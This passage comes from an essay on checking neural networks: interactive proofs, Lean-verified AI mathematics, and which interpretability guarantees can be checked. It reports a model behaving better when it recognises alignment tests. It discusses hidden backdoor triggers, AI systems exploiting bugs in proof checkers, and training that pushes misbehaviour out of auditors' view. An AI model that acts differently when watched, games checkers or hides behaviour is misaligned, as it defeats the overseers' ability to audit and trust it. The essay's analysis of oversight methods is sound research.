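The same method works for a network. Anyone can write its arithmetic as a long series of simple logical steps and turn these into a formula of this kind, with extra variables for the steps. The claim that no input leads to a forbidden output then becomes the claim that a certain total is zero. The checker's work grows only polynomially with the amount of computation in a single run, even if the number of inputs is exponential. *State of the Art Report* (2023) describes a much more general result, which Adi Shamir proved in 1992. Every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof, including the problem of finding the smallest circuit that matches a network on every input.

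In general, the prover has to add up a term for every input, and no prover in the observable universe could do that for 20 by 20 black and white images.

Interactive proofs are more promising for calculations that a helper has enough computing power to carry out. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) cites protocols in which the prover takes only slightly longer than the original calculation. A laboratory that used $10^{20}$ operations to verify a network might use such a protocol to convince a regulator, who has far less computing power, that it had run the verifier correctly. Protocols can also replace the checker's random choices with a calculation that is hard to manipulate, so that the prover can write the proof as a document instead of answering questions. The guarantee then depends on an assumption about which problems are hard. Developers have begun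 to build interactive proofs into verification software, such as *iSMC* (2026), which checks whether a system can reach a forbidden state.

### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues train a model to prove to a fixed checker that each of its answers is right. One of their examples is finding the largest number that divides two numbers. For 84 and 30, the model would answer 6 and add that $3 \times 30 - 84 = 6$. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide $3 \times 30 - 84$, which is 6, so it can't be larger than 6.

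Ordinary test results describe a model's average accuracy, but this checker protects the user on every input. The model may sometimes fail to prove a correct answer, but neither it nor any other model can get the checker to accept a wrong one, except with a tiny probability if the protocol is randomized. The user doesn't have to know anything about the network, and the proof doesn't explain how the network found the answer. The method also requires a precise definition of a correct answer, which nobody has for honesty.

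*Neural Interactive Proofs*, by Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, extends the idea to checkers that are themselves trained networks. This allows for less precisely defined tasks, but the checker's reliability must then be tested too.

*Interactive Classification 5* offers another proposal, for auditing a company that might want to hide how its classifier makes decisions about, say, job applicants. The classifier, Arthur, sees only a small part of each input. A program called Merlin chooses parts that lead Arthur to the right answer, while another, Morgana, looks for parts that mislead it. If Merlin usually succeeds and Morgana rarely does, the parts that Merlin shows must be informative. An auditor can test this with their own Morgana, but needs about as much computing power as the company, because a weaker Morgana might miss misleading parts that a stronger one would find.

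### What mathematicians learned in 2026

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 gives a sense of how much a strong helper can certify. Kevin Buzzard reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% came with some code for the proof checker Lean. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer had counted complete certificates for 42%, which may be too high. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code.

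Even a complete certificate proves only the statement in the code. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The Lean statement of a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry is much harder to inspect, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

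Checking can also require hardware that an expert doesn't have. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He couldn't check that the code compiled until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was even longer, but people confirmed it in a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have been proved never to accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory. Breitner, who created con-leche, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at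 finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people feared they would exploit one instead of writing a real proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche can check Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

De Millo and colleagues were therefore wrong that people must either read a proof or believe it blindly. There was a social process, but it concerned the statement and the checkers, and almost nobody discussed the ideas in the proof.

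De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. They think a real solution needs both. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three new AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they are and puts the Riemann proof last. Levent Alpöge has since admitted that he was joking when he said a written version would take 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

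A readable version may not even describe the proof that the machine checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper which found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. If a developer published a certificate about a network with a plain-language explanation of why the network is safe, the explanation could likewise fail to match the certificate, and could be wrong even if the certificate were valid.

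Mathematicians can take decades to understand a theorem because it doesn't change while they study it. More than twenty years after Appel and Haken's proof, Robin Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that people still did not fully understand the theorem. But developers often replace a language model within months. De Millo and colleagues gave constant change as one reason program proofs would never work like mathematical ones. It is a bigger problem for neural networks, since a new training run can change every weight.

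## Which promises of interpretability can be checked, and which are idle?

A promise to understand a language model is of little use unless somebody can keep it before the developer replaces the model. People can claim that a network is understandable in principle without setting a deadline or naming who will do the work. Strict finitists would call the claim empty, because nobody has learned what it would mean to settle a question by looking through a table with $10^{4699}$ rows. A safety engineer is more likely to accept the claim as true but call it useless, because it gives nobody a reason to rely on the network.

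### Is the claim empty or only useless?

Realists answer the charge that uncheckable claims are empty by pointing out that the causal facts about a network hold whether or not anyone can check them. The weights determine what a model would do on each prompt, so either some prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes it misbehave in a given way, or none does.

Suppose an engineer secretly trains a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain string of 20 random letters. The engineer knows that the sentence "No prompt makes this model misbehave" is false, and can prove it with one run. An auditor who doesn't know the string may have no feasible way to check. But they are both talking about the same model and the same misbehaviour, so it is hard to see how the sentence could be meaningful for the engineer but not for the auditor.

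Strict finitists could accept this, since somebody can write down and run the engineer's prompt. They might deny only that there are facts about prompts nobody could ever run. This hardly matters for safety, because the auditor can't check even a claim limited to the prompts people will actually send without knowing in advance which ones those are.

The charge of uselessness is harder to answer. The argument from enumeration applies to every finite network, including the one with the secret trigger, so learning that a model is understandable in principle is no evidence that it is safe. Compare a test that somebody has carried out. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. The test would reveal the danger with probability $d$, and it never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to

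$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{1-0.1\,d}.$$

| Chance that the test reveals a real danger | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

An enumeration that nobody can carry out leaves the auditor in the top row.

### What a guarantee should state

To decide whether a guarantee is idle for them, people need to know six things about it.

1. **The property.** "The model is honest" doesn't qualify until someone has defined what would count as dishonesty.
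2. **The inputs covered.** These might be a list of prompts, everything close to the prompts on a list, or every possible prompt.
3. **The error allowed.** This could be a tolerance, a failure rate or a chance that the guarantee itself is wrong.
4. **The cost of finding it**, in skilled labour as well as computing.
5. **The cost of checking it**, for somebody who doesn't trust whoever found it.
6. **Who pays.** A certificate that takes 500 gigabytes of memory to check is no use to a person with a laptop, unless they trust someone who has checked it.

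Here is how the main kinds of guarantee compare.

| Guarantee | Property | Inputs | Error allowed | Cost of finding | Cost of checking | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reverse engineering | Right predictions under every intervention | All | None | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody yet |
| Circuit tested on prompts | Circuit reproduces one behaviour | Those tested | An average over the tests | Hours or days of skilled work | Repeating the runs | Anyone with the weights |
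| Certified circuit | Circuit's output stays close to the network's | All those near listed ones | A stated tolerance | Up to 90 minutes of computing for small networks | Another verifier run | A research group, for small networks |
| Compact proof | Accuracy of at least $b$ | All | $1-b$ | Expert work on each task | Seconds or minutes of computing, plus reading the argument | A research group, for tiny networks |
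| Sampling bound | Failure rate below $3/n$ | Random draws from a stated distribution | $3/n$, at 95% confidence | $n$ runs, and something to judge the outputs | About the same again | A large laboratory, for any current model |
| Mechanistic estimate | An average, or the probability of a rare event | A stated distribution | No bound for one particular network | Less than sampling for wide random networks, unknown for trained ones | No cheap method known | The developer, if the method works |

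A guarantee can pass this test and still be the wrong guarantee to ask for. The sampling bound, for example, has an entry in every column but doesn't protect against the engineer's trigger. Full reverse engineering would reveal the trigger, but nobody can say how much effort it would take.

The test also shows how a sound result can be restated as an idle claim. "This circuit reproduces the behaviour on these 1,000 prompts" is easy to check, but "This circuit is how the model does it" covers every prompt, so checking it requires a proof that two networks always agree. Someone summarising the result for a regulator can replace the first claim with the second without any new evidence.

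### What the research programmes promise

The most demanding promise is that of ambitious interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the focus of this approach as complete causal understanding "regardless of cost". The survey recommends it to anyone whose main goal is to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour in the long term, but notes that its results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings.

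Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, did much to start this programme. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) presented the company's research on superposition as a foundation for larger hopes, and described scaling as a challenge still to come. In a later, more cautious note, quoted by Hyperdimensional, Olah wrote that most features might be so rare that researchers can never pick them out, and compared these features to dark matter. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers still said they aimed to "reverse engineer how these models work on the inside", so that people could judge whether the models were fit for purpose.

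Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Its goal is to "fully understand how neural networks work". Gao compares this to using a proper debugger on a program instead of printing out a few values and guessing. Someone who knows why a safety method works also has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. Full understanding has no precise definition, but Gao thinks researchers can measure progress by replacing parts of a model with their explanations and seeing how much worse the model performs. His modest next milestone is an interpretable GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

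In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team promise less and are more specific about how to check whether they have succeeded. They work on "problems on the critical path to AGI going well". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for a problem with future ones.

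Their main example is from Anthropic, whose alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Anyone with the weights and the tests could repeat this. They would have to rule out that the subtraction itself caused the misbehaviour, which Nanda and colleagues consider a core difficulty, but they wouldn't need to understand the rest of the model.

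Near-complete reverse engineering seems far out of reach to the team, though they don't claim it is impossible. This is partly because models now work through long chains of reasoning and use other software, and often compensate when someone disables one of their parts. The team also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a short list of features. They now think they lost time by measuring how accurately these networks reproduced the activations, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features became useful.

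In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that, in setting research budgets, "we should assume" mechanistic interpretability "will not work out". An advanced model takes up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could condense its behaviour into a kilobyte, about a paragraph, which would mean shrinking it at least a billionfold. This argument is weakened by the fact that a long explanation can still be useful if people can search it. Their better argument is that any summary leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

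Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers took months to find the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons at once and adjust those patterns directly, for example to make a model more honest. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that interpretability has already led to better models, beginning with an image classifier in 2013. That is a fair answer to the charge that the field has produced nothing useful, but it doesn't show that interpretability can guarantee how a model will behave.

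Guaranteed safe AI, a programme that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in 2024, has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification. Others can check the proof, and the programme doesn't depend on explaining the network. Andrew Dickson objected the same year that such proofs apply only to the model of the world, and that nobody can model something like human biology accurately enough for the proofs to guarantee much about the real world.

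The programme does well on most of the six points. The property is explicit, and checking the proof may take little work even if finding it took a lot. Dickson's objection concerns the error allowed. A proof that a new drug is harmless in a model of the body puts no limit on the chance that the drug will hurt people through a reaction the model leaves out. The objection has much less force for a system that acts only inside a computer, where the rules are known exactly.

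The Alignment Research Center, which works on mechanistic estimates, separates what is possible in principle from what is possible in practice more clearly than the others. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director, Paul Christiano, describes two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, so it is possible in principle to explain how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 works. Christiano thinks this is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon was, and he gives that a less than even chance.

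To show how far away this is, Christiano imagines giving GPT-5.6 random mathematics problems of a simple kind. Anyone can measure its high success rate by running it, but nobody can deduce that rate from the weights.

### How much of a real model have people explained?

The best-known measurement of coverage is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The method replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features, many of which people can label, and draws an attribution graph of how the active features influenced one another on a single prompt. Whatever the features fail to reproduce goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given and don't explain them.

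The researchers then test a graph by intervening on the model. In the example about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". They also found that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts a line of verse. When they suppressed the planned word "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". They found signs of such planning in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the model doesn't always plan or because the method doesn't always detect it.

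Anthropic's researchers found that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. When the method worked, a trained person could usually get the overall picture in one to two hours, but follow-up tests took more time. In a shorter account, Anthropic put the effort at a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

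At two hours each, graphs for a million prompts would take a thousand people about a year. If the success rate stayed the same, they would gain satisfying insight into 250,000 of those prompts. That would be a lot of evidence for local claims, but an auditor worried about a hidden trigger would have little reason to think those 250,000 prompts included it.

Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking it safe. The share of prompts explained, a quarter, is not the same as the chance of catching a problem. But if that chance were also a quarter, an auditor who began with a 10% probability that the model had a problem would still put it at 7.7% after finding nothing.

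Researchers can explain a model much more completely if they train it to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

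One of the tasks is to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) joined by 9 weights, and works as follows:

1. One neuron detects that there is an opening quotation mark.
2. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
3. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which decides the answer.

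Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 weights, decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result is above a threshold. This explanation predicts that the model will close too few brackets when a list is long. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. In 20 tokens the average is 0.1, and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability.

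That is a good result by the standard of the six points. It specifies a behaviour and makes a prediction about new inputs that anyone with the model can check in seconds. Each circuit took about one researcher-day, and the researchers had chosen the three tasks because they looked simple. Amodei expects a large model to contain millions of circuits. At a day each, a million would take 4,000 working years, not counting the time needed to study how they interact.

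Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. Keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still difficult. Gao and colleagues have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, translating between their activations so that the sparse model can help explain the ordinary one, but the results are preliminary.

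*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers, which is not true of ordinary models. Counting only the non-zero weights is sensible, because if 999 weights in a thousand are zero, someone could claim to have explained 99.9% of the model without explaining any of the others.

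Nick Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B is probably the most encouraging evidence for ordinary models, but it covers neurons one at a time. The 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still describes a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced models.

AI can reduce the labour of explaining circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes tests in which four language models received circuits that researchers had already found and had to work out what each part did. All four could produce useful explanations, though none was best at everything.

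Automated explanations take little effort to produce, so most of the effort goes into checking them. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample, and give 5% as an example. For 30 million features, that would be 1.5 million reviews, or about 125 working years at ten minutes each. The sample doesn't have to be a fixed percentage, though. By the $3/n$ rule, if reviewers found no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen explanations, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand is wrong. But that could still leave almost 30,000 wrong explanations, and a reviewer who wants to rule out deception needs to know whether the feature that matters has one of them.

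### Anthropic's aim for 2027

Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan. As of early December 2026, the company has a few weeks left to meet its goal if "by 2027" means by the start of the year, and almost thirteen months if it means by the end.

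Unlike most promises in the field, the aim has a date, but it doesn't list the problems, define "reliably" or set a limit on cost. To make it checkable, one team could plant 100 different problems in copies of a model, and another could have a week to find each. If the investigators found 90, they could be 95% confident of finding more than 80% of problems like these. Amodei describes a small exercise of this kind, in which several teams identified a flaw that another team had introduced, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, planted problems may be easier to find than those that arise on their own, and much easier than those a capable model tries to hide.

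Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the field is not close. Barez and colleagues report that current methods leave many behaviours only partly explained, often fail on unfamiliar kinds of input and are hard to apply to the most advanced models. They say the idea that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested, and they advise developers to treat interpretability as one of several safeguards. They also list the lack of safety benchmarks as one of the field's most pressing problems. So Anthropic probably won't meet the aim early in 2027, and if it announced later in the year that it had, outsiders would have no agreed way to check.

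Individual successes, such as the one with Sonnet 4.5, show that interpretability can detect some serious problems, but we would need to know how many it misses to judge whether it can detect most of them.

### Can an unreachable ideal still guide research?

Gao concedes that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible, but thinks research is about making big bets with big payoffs. One commenter on his essay argues that the goal is unattainable however one states it. No person can hold all the detail of a large model in their head. A weaker goal is for a person to be able to answer any one question, given plenty of time to look up the relevant parts. But to be sure of the answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires knowing the whole model. If we settle for answers that are probably right, the commenter sees little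 reason to call the programme ambitious.

The objection's key step, about the rest of the model, is too strong as a general claim. In the XOR network, a two-line argument rules out every output above 1. A proof about a larger network can also cover parts that nobody has examined individually, if it bounds their combined effect. Nobody has a useful bound of that kind for language models, so the objection is right about current practice.

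An unreachable ideal can still be useful if we can measure how far we are from it. No real heat engine reaches the maximum efficiency that Sadi Carnot discovered in 1824, but engineers can calculate that limit and see how far below it an engine is. Interpretability has no such scale yet. Amodei's figures, 30 million features found out of perhaps a billion, suggest that about 3% have been found, but the billion is a guess. Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of explanations that researchers can think of. Researchers can't use those tests to tell which of two methods is better, so in practice they use weaker tests and make them stricter as the methods improve.

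Getting closer to an ideal isn't always an improvement. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. Partial explanations carry a similar risk. Suppose researchers can see 95% of what matters in a model, and its developer trains it until nothing bad shows up there. Training may have removed the bad behaviour, or moved it into the other 5%. Another comment on Gao's essay raises this problem for pragmatic methods and argues that ambitious ones should resist it better, because they help people correct the cause instead of the warning sign. That is plausible once the explanation is nearly complete, but until then researchers will have to work with partial ones.

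The choice of goal also affects which projects people attempt. In a comment on Nanda and colleagues' post, Richard Ngo complained that much of the field no longer aims at the kind of understanding that could solve the problem of misaligned AI. He wanted younger researchers to know that they could in principle aim for it, so that they don't give up on it without knowing what it was. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues don't object to others pursuing the ambitious goal, but want to judge the results by whether they help with real tasks. The bracket circuit would do well by that standard, since researchers who wanted to understand a model completely found a mistake that ordinary models also make.

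Christiano estimates that the Alignment Research Center has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks the Center has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
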